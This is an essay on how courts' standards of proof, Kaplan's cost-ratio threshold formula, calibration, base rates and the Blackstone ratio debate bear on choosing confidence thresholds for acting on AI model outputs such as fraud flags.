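# Setting error thresholds for AI outputs by the logic of legal standards of proof

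## How courts match the certainty they require to the cost of a mistake

A standard of proof is the degree of conviction that a court requires before it finds against someone. The best known is "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard in criminal trials. Courts ask for less in an ordinary lawsuit over money. The usual explanation is that sending an innocent person to prison is much worse than letting a guilty one go, while making the wrong person pay a debt is about as bad as letting the right person escape it. Organisations that deploy AI systems, called deployers here, face a similar choice. A model estimates how likely it is that a payment is fraudulent or an answer is correct, and the deployer has to decide how high that estimate must be before it triggers any action. Whether deployers can learn from courts depends on how the courts' reasoning works and how well it holds up.

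A decision about whether to act on a claim can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is acting on a claim that is untrue, such as by convicting an innocent person or blocking an honest payment. A false negative is failing to act on a claim that is true, such as by acquitting a guilty person or letting a fraudulent payment through. Raising the standard of proof reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The burden of proof is separate from the standard and determines which side loses if the evidence falls short, and therefore what happens by default. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden, so a defendant whose guilt remains in doubt is acquitted.

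American law has three main standards of proof. "Preponderance of the evidence", the usual one in civil cases, means more likely than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is higher, and courts use it in cases such as fraud, deportation and loss of citizenship. "Beyond a reasonable doubt", the criminal standard, is the highest. English law recognises only two, the criminal standard and the "balance of probabilities", its name for a preponderance. Judges have mostly refused to attach a percentage to reasonable doubt.

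### Three cases in the US Supreme Court

The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) contains the classic judicial statement of the argument that the standard of proof should depend on the harm a mistake would do. A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge agreed with the boy's lawyer that the proof did not reach beyond a reasonable doubt, but made the finding anyway because state law required only a preponderance of the evidence in juvenile cases. The boy was sent to a training school for 18 months, and the state could extend his stay until he turned 18, for a total of six years. New York's highest court had called the difference between the two standards "tenuous", although that difference had decided the case. The Supreme Court reversed and held that the Constitution requires the criminal standard for children accused of crimes,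 as it does for adults.

Justice William Brennan's majority opinion focuses on the liberty and good name that the accused could lose. Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurrence also considers the harm of acquitting a guilty person. He wrote that judges and jurors can only form a belief about what probably happened, and will sometimes be wrong. The standard of proof affects how often each kind of error occurs, so he argued that the choice of standard should "reflect an assessment of the comparative social disutility" of the two. In a suit for money, a wrong verdict for one side is in general no more serious than a wrong verdict for the other, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough. In a criminal trial, society regards a wrongful conviction as far worse than a wrongful acquittal.

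MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes, *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, offer one reason to treat the two civil errors as equally serious. Once a harm has happened, somebody has to bear the loss, and if the court awards nothing, the injured person bears it. A criminal court, by contrast, can decline to punish anyone.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how much proof a state needs to confine someone in a mental hospital indefinitely. Frank O'Neal Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him. He conceded that he was ill but disputed that he was dangerous. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough, and Addington wanted the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Justices required clear and convincing evidence, which lies between the two. Chief Justice Warren Burger described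 the three standards as points on a continuum, each dividing the risk of error differently. The parties share that risk about equally in a dispute over money, while society bears almost all of it in a criminal trial. Burger reasoned that a person facing confinement should not bear an equal share of the risk, because a mistake would injure him much more than it would injure the state.

That reasoning rules out the preponderance standard, but Burger needed other arguments against the criminal standard, and he had two main ones. First, a seriously ill person whom a court wrongly releases goes without treatment and is "neither wholly at liberty nor free of stigma", while doctors and relatives have repeated chances to notice a wrongful commitment and correct it. A false negative is therefore worse than in a criminal trial, and a false positive is less bad. Second, psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain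 that the U.S. Supreme Court saw "a serious question" whether a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone is both ill and dangerous. If it could not, many patients in desperate need of treatment might not get it.

The second argument lowers the standard of proof because the evidence is weak, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the cost of a mistake sets the standard. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article that revisits the case, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt and left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and the legislature. Burger also acknowledged that little was known about the standards' practical effect, as the Court had found no study comparing how juries apply all three.

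The most explicit comparison of errors is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982). New York could permanently end parents' rights in their children by proving neglect by a preponderance of the evidence. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for a majority of five, objected that this standard treats the two possible errors as nearly equal. If a court wrongly leaves the parents' rights in place, the child remains in "an uneasy status quo". If it wrongly ends them, it destroys a family that no later hearing can restore. The majority required at least clear and convincing evidence, which Blackmun noted New York already demanded to prove a traffic offence.

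This comparison depends heavily on the false negative being mild. By the time of such a hearing, the child had been in care for more than a year, and the judge could extend the foster placement if the state failed to prove its case. If failure had meant sending the child back to a violent home, the harms of the two errors would have been much closer.

Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues dissented, arguing that New York had made a good-faith effort to balance the interests of parent, child and state, and that the majority had focused on the standard of proof while ignoring the state's other protections for parents. The U.S. Supreme Court majority replied that lawyers and hearings give a judge information, but only the standard of proof sets how sure the judge must be. It added that the standard must be fixed in advance for a whole class of cases, so that everyone knows who bears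 the risk of a mistake.

English courts treat similar family cases differently from American courts. Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reported a unanimous House of Lords decision, *Re B*, on the facts a court must find before it can place a child in care. Baroness Hale said in that case that neither the seriousness of the allegation nor the seriousness of the consequences should affect the standard of proof. A year later, the UK Supreme Court called this settled law in a case where the trial judge had gone on to approve a child's placement for adoption. A care order is less severe than permanently ending parental rights, so the two countries' rules do not directly contradict each other. But an American lawyer would expect the gravity of the outcome to affect the standard, which it does not in England.

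### Kaplan's rule

Harlan's concurrence cites "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process", an article the law professor John Kaplan had published two years earlier. The article compares errors arithmetically. According to Ligertwood's *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), Kaplan starts from the premise that a rational decision-maker picks the action with the lower expected cost, meaning the cost of a mistake multiplied by the probability of making it.

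Call the probability that the claim is true *p*. Let a false positive cost *A* and a false negative cost *B*. Acting is a mistake only if the claim is false, which has probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*A*. Holding back is a mistake only if the claim is true, so its expected cost is *pB*. Acting is the better choice when

(1 − *p*)*A* < *pB*

Adding *pA* to both sides gives *A* < *p*(*A* + *B*), and dividing by *A* + *B* gives the rule:

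*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which one should act. It depends on the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a false positive is than a false negative.

| Cost of a false positive : cost of a false negative | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 : 4 | 0.20 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 : 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 : 1 | 0.91 |
| 99 : 1 | 0.99 |

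If the two errors are equally bad, the formula gives the civil standard. The ten-to-one row takes its number from William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, though it is debatable whether his ten describes how much worse one error is than the other. The formula also works in reverse. Anyone who requires 99% certainty before acting in effect treats a false positive as 99 times as bad as a false negative.

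The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Doubling both gives 2*A* / (2*A* + 2*B*), which equals *A* / (*A* + *B*). A wrongful conviction for murder is far worse than one for shoplifting, but freeing a murderer is also far worse than freeing a shoplifter. If both costs are a hundred times larger for murder, Kaplan's rule requires the same certainty in both trials. Whether the two costs do rise together surely varies with the crime, and the MIT OpenCourseWare notes leave that question to students. Either way, high stakes are not a reason for a higher standard unless we know which error they attach to. Burger's first argument in *Addington* has this form, and so does Baroness Hale's remark in *Re B* that the consequences are serious either way, because a child whom the court wrongly leaves at home may come to harm.

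The scale of the costs affects how much to spend on further inquiry. Suppose wrongly acting costs 3, wrongly holding back costs 1, and the probability that acting is right is exactly 0.75. Both choices then have an expected cost of 0.75. If both costs double, each choice has an expected cost of 1.5, so an inquiry that would settle the question is worth twice as much. High stakes on both sides are a reason to investigate further, or to pass the case to a person who can, but they don't change the threshold for acting.

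*A* and *B* are easy to get wrong. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, a long critique of numerical methods in court, points out that each cost is how much better the right decision would have been than the wrong one. His example rates the four possible results of a trial on a scale from 0 to 1. Convicting a guilty person gets 1, acquitting an innocent one 2/3, acquitting a guilty one 1/2 and convicting an innocent one 0. A false positive therefore costs 2/3 − 0 and a false negative 1 − 1/2, so the formula gives a threshold of 4/7, or about 57%. The same subtraction applies outside court. When a system withholds a correct answer, the cost includes whatever good the answer would have done, even if withholding it does no visible harm.

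Few people would convict anyone on a 57% probability of guilt, and Tribe thought the problem went beyond the choice of numbers. How much we regret a wrongful conviction depends on how it came about. Convicting an innocent person whom the jury thought only slightly more likely than not to be guilty is worse than convicting one against whom the evidence looked overwhelming. If so, *A* changes with *p*, and there may be no single threshold. He also thought that Harlan's argument proves too little. If wrongful convictions are worse than wrongful acquittals, prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof than civil plaintiffs do, but perhaps 9/10 would be enough. The comparison doesn't justify the near-certainty that the *Winship* majority wanted unless someone also defends a very lopsided cost ratio.

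Scholars have also considered who should use the formula. Ligertwood imagines a man on trial for one of a string of burglaries. He has a bad record, no job and no family to support. A jury that weighed the harm of each possible mistake for itself might decide that convicting him wrongly would do little harm and freeing him wrongly a great deal, and so convict on slight evidence. The law has never allowed juries to do this. Kaplan, by contrast, held that in a rational system the probability needed to convict would vary with the crime and even with the particular defendant. Tribe proposed that whoever writes the rules should weigh these harms, rather than whoever decides the case, which fits well with the requirement in *Santosky* that the standard be fixed beforehand.

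Tribe found Kaplan's formula incomplete even for a rule-maker, because it ignores how many innocent people come to trial and how many of them a given threshold would convict. He sketched an alternative in which the rule-maker first works out which combinations of results are achievable. One set of procedures might convict, say, 80% of the guilty and 1.2% of the innocent, while another might convict more of both. The rule-maker then picks the combination he prefers. Tribe had serious reservations about this method too, but unlike Kaplan's formula, it takes into account the rates at which a whole system errs.

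### From a model's score to a probability

Engineers would recognise Tribe's percentages. *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification* (Cullerne Bown, 2018) treats the work of criminal courts as binary classification, the sorting of cases into two classes, and applies measures that other disciplines developed for evaluating such systems. A deployer who wants to borrow from the courts would first need to turn the model's score into a probability, because Kaplan's rule requires one.

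A model gives each case a score, which is higher the more the case resembles those the model learned to pick out. Many scores run from 0 to 1, like probabilities, but they can be used as probabilities only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the actual frequency. To check this, one collects many cases that scored about 0.9 and counts how many are true positives. If the model is well calibrated, about 90% will be. If only 60% are, the score may still be useful for ranking cases, but a deployer who sets the threshold at 0.9 because a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative will be acting on far weaker grounds than intended.

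Calibration can also hold in one setting and fail in another, because it depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the claim is true. Suppose a model flags insurance claims as fraudulent when they score 0.9 or more. It flags 90% of fraudulent claims and has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that it flags 5% of honest claims. The developer tested the model on a set in which half the claims were fraudulent, but only 2% of the insurer's real claims are fraudulent.

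| | Developer's test set | Insurer's real claims |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims (base rate) | 5,000 (50%) | 200 (2%) |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 4,500 | 180 |
| Honest claims flagged | 250 | 490 |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 95% | 27% |

The false positive rate is 5% in both columns, but a flag that was right 95% of the time in testing is wrong nearly three times out of four in use. Suppose the insurer decides that rejecting an honest claim is three times as bad as paying a fraudulent one. Under Kaplan's rule, it should then reject a claim only when the probability of fraud is above 0.75. Flagged claims as a group are well above that threshold in the test set but far below it in use, even if their scores suggest otherwise.

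Lawyers recognise that an unlikely claim needs stronger evidence to meet the same standard of proof. In a 2001 House of Lords case, Lord Hoffmann observed that it takes better evidence to persuade us that an animal in Regent's Park was more likely than not a lioness than to persuade us, to the same standard, that it was an Alsatian. *Comment on Laudan* (Koppl, 2018) gives a numerical example. If the chance of guilt is 50% before the main evidence comes in, reaching 90% takes evidence nine times as likely to arise if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. If the chance is 10%, the evidence has to be 81 times as likely.

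Koppl was replying to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who had proposed a lower standard of proof, around 70%, for defendants with serious criminal records because he thought freeing them does more harm. Kaplan's rule permits this. But as well as lowering the threshold, a serious record raises the jury's starting estimate of guilt. Koppl was unhappy that, by his calculation, a jury starting at 80% could convict even though the rest of the evidence points towards innocence.

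Laudan based his argument on a cost, but the U.S. Supreme Court lowered a standard of proof for a different reason in *Jones v. United States* (1983), when it allowed people acquitted of crimes by reason of insanity to be committed indefinitely on a preponderance of the evidence. *Addington* had required stronger proof, partly out of concern that a court might confine someone for behaviour that was merely odd, and the Justices thought this error was less likely after an insanity acquittal. Under Kaplan's rule, that is a reason to expect the evidence to meet the standard more often, not a reason to lower it. A deployer makes the same mistake by lowering the threshold for a group in which fraud is common when the model's probabilities already include the group's base rate, because this counts the base rate twice against each member.

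## Blackstone's ten to one and the difference between a ratio of errors and a threshold

In his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, published in the 1760s, William Blackstone wrote that letting ten guilty people escape is better than making one innocent person suffer. He was discussing circumstantial evidence of serious crimes, which he thought courts should admit only cautiously, and he borrowed two rules from an earlier judge, Matthew Hale. A court should not convict a man of theft merely because he won't explain how he got someone's goods, and it should not convict anyone of killing until the body is found. Hale knew of two cases in which courts had executed people for murdering someone who was still alive.

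Blackstone gave no percentage. Later writers derived one by treating a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which under Kaplan's rule puts the threshold at 10/11, or about 91%. Dhami and colleagues, in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, trace the common view that reasonable doubt means about 90% certainty to this reading of the maxim. Hale's version of the maxim has five guilty to one innocent, which gives 83%, and Benjamin Franklin's has a hundred to one, which gives 99%.

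The 91% threshold is defensible as a statement of values. But Michael DeKay proved in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) that a court which convicts only above 91% won't necessarily free about ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts, though many lawyers assumed it would.

### Two courts with the same threshold

Two hypothetical courts with well-calibrated probabilities each try 1,000 people and convict anyone whose probability of guilt is above 91%. In Court A, the evidence puts 500 defendants at 95% and the other 500 at 50%. In Court B, it puts 900 at 95% and 100 at 10%.

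| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 500 | 900 |
| Innocent people convicted | 25 | 45 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 250 | 10 |
| Guilty people acquitted for each innocent person convicted | 10 | 0.2 |
| Share of all innocent defendants convicted | 9% | 33% |

Court A achieves Blackstone's ratio exactly, but Court B, which applies the same standard just as faithfully, convicts more than four innocent people for every guilty one it frees. The threshold determines the verdict at a given probability of guilt, but not how many defendants fall at each probability. That depends on how well the court can tell guilty people from innocent ones and on what share of defendants are guilty. DeKay showed that, depending on these two factors, a 91% threshold can produce any ratio of errors.

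By Blackstone's own values, Court B is doing better than Court A. If each wrongful conviction counts as ten units of harm and each wrongful acquittal as one, Court A's errors add up to 500 units and Court B's to 460. To reach a ratio of ten to one, Court B would have to raise its threshold and acquit about 303 of the people it now convicts, all of them 95% likely to be guilty. That would spare about 15 innocent people and free about 288 guilty ones, raising the total harm to roughly 596 units. DeKay therefore saw the problem as the wish to achieve a particular ratio of errors, not the use of probability thresholds.

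Justice Harlan's concurrence in *Winship* does not make this mistake. As DeKay pointed out, Harlan said only that a lower standard would mean fewer wrongful acquittals and more wrongful convictions, which is true within a single court with the same defendants and evidence. Tribe and others took him to believe that the criminal standard would produce more wrongful acquittals than wrongful convictions. The Supreme Court has at different times discussed how bad the two errors are and how often each occurs, but according to DeKay it had never equated severity with frequency.

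In 2018 Cullerne Bown described DeKay's argument as still unrefuted, but people have continued to look for percentages in Blackstone-like ratios. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, by Pi, Parisi and Luppi, collected such ratios from the courts of all fifty states and the federal courts, and urged judges to give jurors a percentage calculated from them. The calculation works if a judge who cites ten to one means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If the judge means that courts should acquit ten guilty people for every innocent person they convict, calculating a percentage also requires facts about defendants and evidence that the judge doesn't have.

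### What "under 1% false positives" promises

An error rate differs from both a threshold and an error ratio. The best-known example is the 5% significance level in scientific research. A researcher testing a drug calls a result significant if a drug that does nothing would produce a result at least that striking less than 5% of the time. This limits false positives to about 5% of the tests on ineffective drugs. The probability that a significant result is right also depends on what share of the drugs tested work and how often the test detects the ones that do, so the 5% level doesn't make a significant result 95% likely to be right.

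Courts sometimes treat significance levels as standards of proof. In *Error Costs, Legal Standards of Proof and Statistical Significance*, Burtis, Gelbach and Kobayashi (2017) argue that a fixed significance level is generally inconsistent with both the standards courts use and the standards they should use. They would replace it with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The two methods can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a pattern in a firm's accounts would arise in 4% of honest firms and 2% of fraudulent ones. The pattern would count as significant evidence of fraud at the 5% level, but the likelihood ratio favors honesty because the pattern is twice as common among honest firms.

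Error rates alone don't determine the ratio of errors either, because the ratio also depends on the share of suspects who are guilty. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* models a hypothetical legal system that relies on forensic examiners to match patterns. When the examiners are at their strictest, the system convicts 53.2% of the guilty and 0.61% of the innocent. When they are at their most lenient, it convicts 76.4% and 8.1%. At the strictest setting, if nine in ten suspects are guilty, the system frees about 690 guilty people for each innocent person it convicts. If only one in ten is guilty, it frees between eight and nine.

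A deployer that promises "under 1% false positives" is normally promising an error rate, meaning that its system will flag fewer than 1% of the cases in which the claim is untrue. The deployer can control this rate directly by testing the model on known negative cases and raising the cut-off until fewer than 1% of them exceed it. It doesn't need to know the base rate, provided the negative cases in actual use resemble the ones it tested. The table shows what the promise leaves open, using 10,000 cases and a system that flags exactly 1% of the negative ones and 80% of the positive ones.

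| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Missed cases for each false flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 50 | 99% | 20 |
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 0.5% | 40 | about 100 | 29% | 0.1 |

A customer who hears "under 1% false positives" may well think that fewer than one accusation in a hundred is wrong. In the last row, seven in ten are wrong even though the deployer has kept its promise. To promise a limit on the share of accusations that are wrong, the deployer needs a threshold on a calibrated probability. Accusing only when the probability of guilt is above 91% keeps that share below 9%, whatever the base rate, as long as the calibration holds.

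The false positive rate still matters because it measures the risk to an innocent person. An innocent defendant would much rather be tried in Court A, where the risk of conviction is 9%, than in Court B, where it is 33%, even though Court B does less harm in total. Kaplan's rule doesn't account for this preference because it adds up harm across everyone. A deployer might reasonably set its threshold to minimize total harm and also cap the false positive rate, but the two requirements are likely to conflict when the evidence against some innocent people is strong.

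### Disputes over what the errors cost

All of this assumes that someone can say how bad each error is. The law professor Erik Lillquist argued in *Recasting Reasonable Doubt* (2002) that the calculation should also include the value of convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, and that the appropriate threshold will then vary between cases. If a wrongful conviction scores −10, a wrongful acquittal −1 and both correct verdicts 0, the threshold is 91%. If convicting a guilty person is worth +4, perhaps because it prevents further crimes, a wrongful acquittal loses five units instead of one and the threshold falls to 10/15, or 67%. If acquitting an innocent person is also worth +4, the threshold rises to 14/19, or 74%.

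Kaplan treated leaving out correct verdicts as a matter of convenience. Cullerne Bown notes that this is safe only on certain assumptions, for example that correct verdicts have no value or that each is exactly as good as the corresponding wrong verdict is bad. The formula still holds if each error is weighted by the difference in value between the right decision and the wrong one, as Tribe insisted. Lillquist's point counts against inserting Blackstone's ten into the formula without asking what it measures.

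His further conclusion, that the threshold should vary with the case, is harder to accept. Picinali (2013), in *Two meanings of 'reasonableness'*, replies that reasonable doubt does not suit a sliding scale. Such a scale is also dangerous in practice because, as Kaplan recognised, a jury might think a defendant so dangerous that convicting him would be better than acquitting him even if he were innocent. A jury with those values should convict at any probability of guilt, and DeKay observes that the idea of a threshold then loses its meaning.

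DeKay also answered Tribe's worry that there may be no single threshold if the cost of a wrongful conviction depends on how strong the evidence was. Suppose that, as the probability of guilt rises, the cost of a wrongful conviction falls linearly and the cost of a wrongful acquittal rises linearly. The advantage of convicting over acquitting is then a quadratic function of the probability. It is negative at a probability of 0 and positive at a probability of 1, so it crosses zero only once in between, and there is a single threshold. If the two costs change at the same rate, Kaplan's formula gives that threshold, with the cost of a wrongful conviction measured at a probability of 0 and the cost of a wrongful acquittal at a probability of 1.

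Larry Laudan, the philosopher who wanted a lower standard for defendants with serious records, thinks lawyers undercount the harm that guilty people do after courts free them. In *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, Laudan (2008) calls the preoccupation with false convictions myopic. He would compare an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with the risk of becoming the victim of someone falsely acquitted. According to *In Defence of Reasonable Doubt*, he takes crime statistics to suggest that the average citizen is more likely to be a victim of violent crime than to be falsely convicted, and that the harms of such crime are worse in aggregate.

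Findley (2018) questions both how Laudan counts false acquittals and how he weighs the harms. False acquittals are hard to count because an acquittal doesn't show whether the defendant was guilty, so any estimate depends on an assumption about how many were. To set the standard of proof, we would need to know how many more guilty people courts would convict under a lower one, and we couldn't learn that from even a perfect count. If Court A cut its threshold from 91% to 70%, it would still acquit all 250 of the guilty people it acquits now, because the evidence puts their probability of guilt at only 50%. Laudan's statistics may show that false acquittals do great harm without showing that the standard of proof causes it. It should also count against his argument that the real offender often stays free when a court convicts the wrong person, so a false conviction can cause the same harm.

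The law professor Daniel Epps has made the broadest attack. Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, accepts that a false conviction may be much worse than a false acquittal, but denies that this justifies what he calls the Blackstone principle, the policy of reducing false convictions even if that means more errors overall. The policy became prominent when death was the only penalty for many crimes. Today, he argues, we should compare whole systems, because one that favours defendants may treat innocent people worse in other ways. Legislators may make up for a lower chance of conviction with harsher sentences, which innocent people who are convicted also serve. If crime increases, so will arrests and trials, which creates more opportunities for error. For example, if the rate of wrongful conviction fell from 5% to 4.5% but the number of innocent defendants rose from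 1,000 to 1,200, wrongful convictions would rise from 50 to 54.

Bronsteen and Masur (2015), in *The Overlooked Benefits of the Blackstone Principle*, replied with research on happiness, which suggests that being convicted at all affects a person's well-being much more than the length of the sentence does. On that evidence, longer sentences for some innocent people are acceptable if others escape conviction. Joel Johnson, in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, agreed that one should compare whole systems but thought Epps had examined only one side of the comparison. He argued that many of the pressures Epps described would act on police, prosecutors and legislators whichever error courts tried harder to avoid.

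Epps (2016), in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, conceded that his analysis had been incomplete and one-sided, that he had not shown the principle to be harmful to innocent defendants on balance, and that it would be premature to recommend any change in the law. He also praised a defence of the high criminal standard by the legal philosopher Alec Walen, which rests on what people deserve and not only on consequences. But he still held that a judgment about one case doesn't determine how a system should be designed. Even if a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, it doesn't follow that every jury should lean heavily towards acquittal. That seems right, and his critics mostly argued about the size of the effects. The relative harm of the two errors is then a starting point for setting the threshold, which a rule-maker may have to revise once people respond to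 the rule.

### What judges and jurors mean by reasonable doubt

Since the late 1960s, researchers have asked judges and potential jurors what probability they attach to reasonable doubt. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, reported a survey that asked judges to translate the phrase into a probability. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reviews this and later work and adds a survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who filled in questionnaires at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues (2025), in *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, inferred thresholds from people's decisions instead of asking for a number. They gave each of 5,468 people online a short scenario with evidence of a stated strength, asked for a yes-or-no decision, and worked out the strength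 at which half would say yes.

The last column below applies Kaplan's rule in reverse to find the cost ratio that each figure implies.

| Group | Sample | Probability for reasonable doubt | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and federal judges, Simon and Mahan | about 400 | mean 89% | 8 |
| Jurors in an Illinois county, same study | 69 | mean 79% | 4 |
| Sociology students, same study | 88 | mean 89% | 8 |
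| Judges of one federal court in New York, 1978 | 10 | range 76% to 95% | 3 to 19 |
| Federal judges, 1982 | 195 | mean 90.3% | 9 |
| Trial judges, 2007 to 2012 | 124 | mean 90.1%, standard deviation 7.0 | 9 |
| Adults eligible for jury service, 1996 | 480 | 61% | 1.6 |
| Online participants given legal scenarios, 2025 | part of 5,468 | 82.6% | 5 |

The judges' averages are stable over four decades and close to Blackstone's 91%, but the samples are weaker than this agreement suggests. Only a third of the judges approached for Simon and Mahan's survey replied, and Radford (1988), in *Statistical Error and Legal Error*, considered the results seriously flawed partly for that reason. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes its judges as a convenience sample.

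The averages also hide disagreement among the judges. In the early survey, about a third answered 100%, another third 90% or 95%, and the rest 80%. Near the top of the scale, a difference of a few percentage points implies a very different view of how much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal. In the 2007 to 2012 survey, a judge one standard deviation below the mean would convict at 83%, which implies that a false conviction is five times as bad as a false acquittal. A judge one standard deviation above the mean would require 97%, which implies that it is more than thirty times as bad.

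Lay people set lower figures and disagree more. In a University of Manchester study that Radford cites, a third of the subjects put reasonable doubt below 70% and another third put it above 90%. In experiments by Svein Magnussen and colleagues, reported in the Norwegian journal Psykologtidsskriftet, most members of mock juries, including police officers, were willing to convict at a probability of guilt no higher than 60%. Those juries had received no instructions, so the result may reflect what people think is sufficient without guidance. Hartsough and colleagues also found that participants in legal scenarios needed evidence of only about 55% without any instruction, but nearly 83% after an instruction on reasonable doubt.

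The same instruction produced a threshold of only 66% in scenarios about medicine, science or finance. Different stakes may explain part of this gap, but legal decisions remained stricter even when Hartsough and colleagues made the stakes equal. Kaplan's rule doesn't account for this remaining difference. Either people see more at stake in a criminal verdict than the experiment captured, or they require more certainty in court for reasons unrelated to the stakes.

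## Why courts refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt

The Supreme Court of Nevada reversed a conviction in *McCullough v. State* (1983) after the trial judge had told jurors where reasonable doubt falls on a scale from zero to ten. During jury selection, the judge put probable cause, the standard at a preliminary hearing, at about one, the civil standard at just over five, and reasonable doubt at about "seven and a half, if you had to put it on a scale". The defense lawyer didn't object, which would normally have ruled out an appeal on the point, but the Supreme Court considered it as a constitutional question.

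The court called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and warned that quantifying it might lower the prosecution's burden and would probably confuse jurors. McCullough's jurors might have thought that a 75% chance of each fact was enough to convict. That worry is about a low number rather than numbers in general. Under Kaplan's rule, 75% implies that a wrongful conviction is only three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and a judge who had said nine and a half on the same scale would have conveyed a much stricter standard. The reversal also didn't rest on the scale alone. The judge had told jurors that the prosecution need not prove guilt to an absolute certainty, and section 175.211 of the Nevada Revised Statutes forbids judges to give any definition of reasonable doubt except the statute's, which requires "an abiding conviction of the truth of the charge".

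Words can also set the standard too low. In *Collins v. State* (1995), the same court reversed eleven convictions after a judge described reasonable doubt as only "a little stronger" than the ordinary civil standard and not quite as strict as the intermediate one.

### The couple in the yellow car

The California case People v. Collins is the best-known example of the misuse of numbers in court. In 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She saw a young blonde woman running away. A neighbour saw a white woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who roughly fitted the description, but Brooks could not identify Janet, and the neighbour had earlier been unsure about Malcolm.

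The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule, under which the probability that several independent events all occur is the product of their separate probabilities. The instructor couldn't say how common yellow cars were, so the prosecutor suggested his own figures.

| Characteristic | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1/10 |
| Man with moustache | 1/4 |
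| Woman with ponytail | 1/10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1/3 |
| Black man with beard | 1/10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1/1,000 |

Multiplying them gives one in 12 million, which he presented as the chance that the Collinses were innocent. He called his figures conservative and told the jury the real chance was more like one in a billion. The jury convicted both, and Malcolm appealed.

Justice Sullivan's opinion for the Supreme Court of California in *People v. Collins* (1968) found several errors in the calculation. The prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six figures, and the characteristics were not independent. Most men with beards also have moustaches, and if all of them do, the moustache adds nothing and the result becomes one in 3 million. The calculation also assumed that the witnesses had described the robbers correctly, although the driver might have worn a false beard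 and the woman might have been a light-skinned Black woman with bleached hair. Even a small chance of such a mistake is far larger than one in 12 million.

The remaining error would have spoiled the argument even with perfect data. One in 12 million was supposed to be the chance that a couple picked at random would fit the description, but the jury needed to know the chance that a couple who did fit it were innocent. Sullivan calculated that if about 12 million couples could have been in the area, and at least one fitted the description, the chance that a second one did too was over 40%. That figure understates the problem, because one would expect about one couple among the 12 million to match by luck in addition to the guilty couple. If nothing but the description pointed to the Collinses, they were as likely to be the innocent couple as the guilty one.

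Sullivan saw no inherent conflict between mathematics and law, and in *People v. Soto* (1999) the Supreme Court of California accepted the product rule for DNA evidence because population geneticists generally accept that use. *Collins* is therefore a precedent against using bad statistics and misreading good ones, and doesn't show that courts should never use a number.

### Tribe's objections

Laurence Tribe, who had worked on the *Collins* opinion as a law clerk, made a broader argument in *Trial by Mathematics*. He mainly opposed a proposal by Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley that experts should help jurors combine statistics with other evidence using Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

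Tribe's most practical objection was that quantifiable evidence crowds out other considerations. Finkelstein and Fairley imagined a man accused of stabbing his girlfriend, with other evidence putting the probability of his guilt at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Police then find a palm print on the knife that matches his and would match one person in a thousand. If the killer was certain to leave a print, and an innocent man's would match only by coincidence, the match is 1,000 times as likely if he is guilty. The odds become 1,000 to 3, or 99.7%. Tribe instead assumed a 10% chance that a guilty man would leave no print, because he wore gloves or wiped the handle, and a 10% chance that an innocent man had been framed with his own knife. The match is then only about nine times as likely if the man is guilty, and the probability of guilt drops to 75%. Finkelstein and Fairley had left out framing because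 nobody has data on how often it happens. The print also doesn't show whether the man intended to kill, which murder requires.

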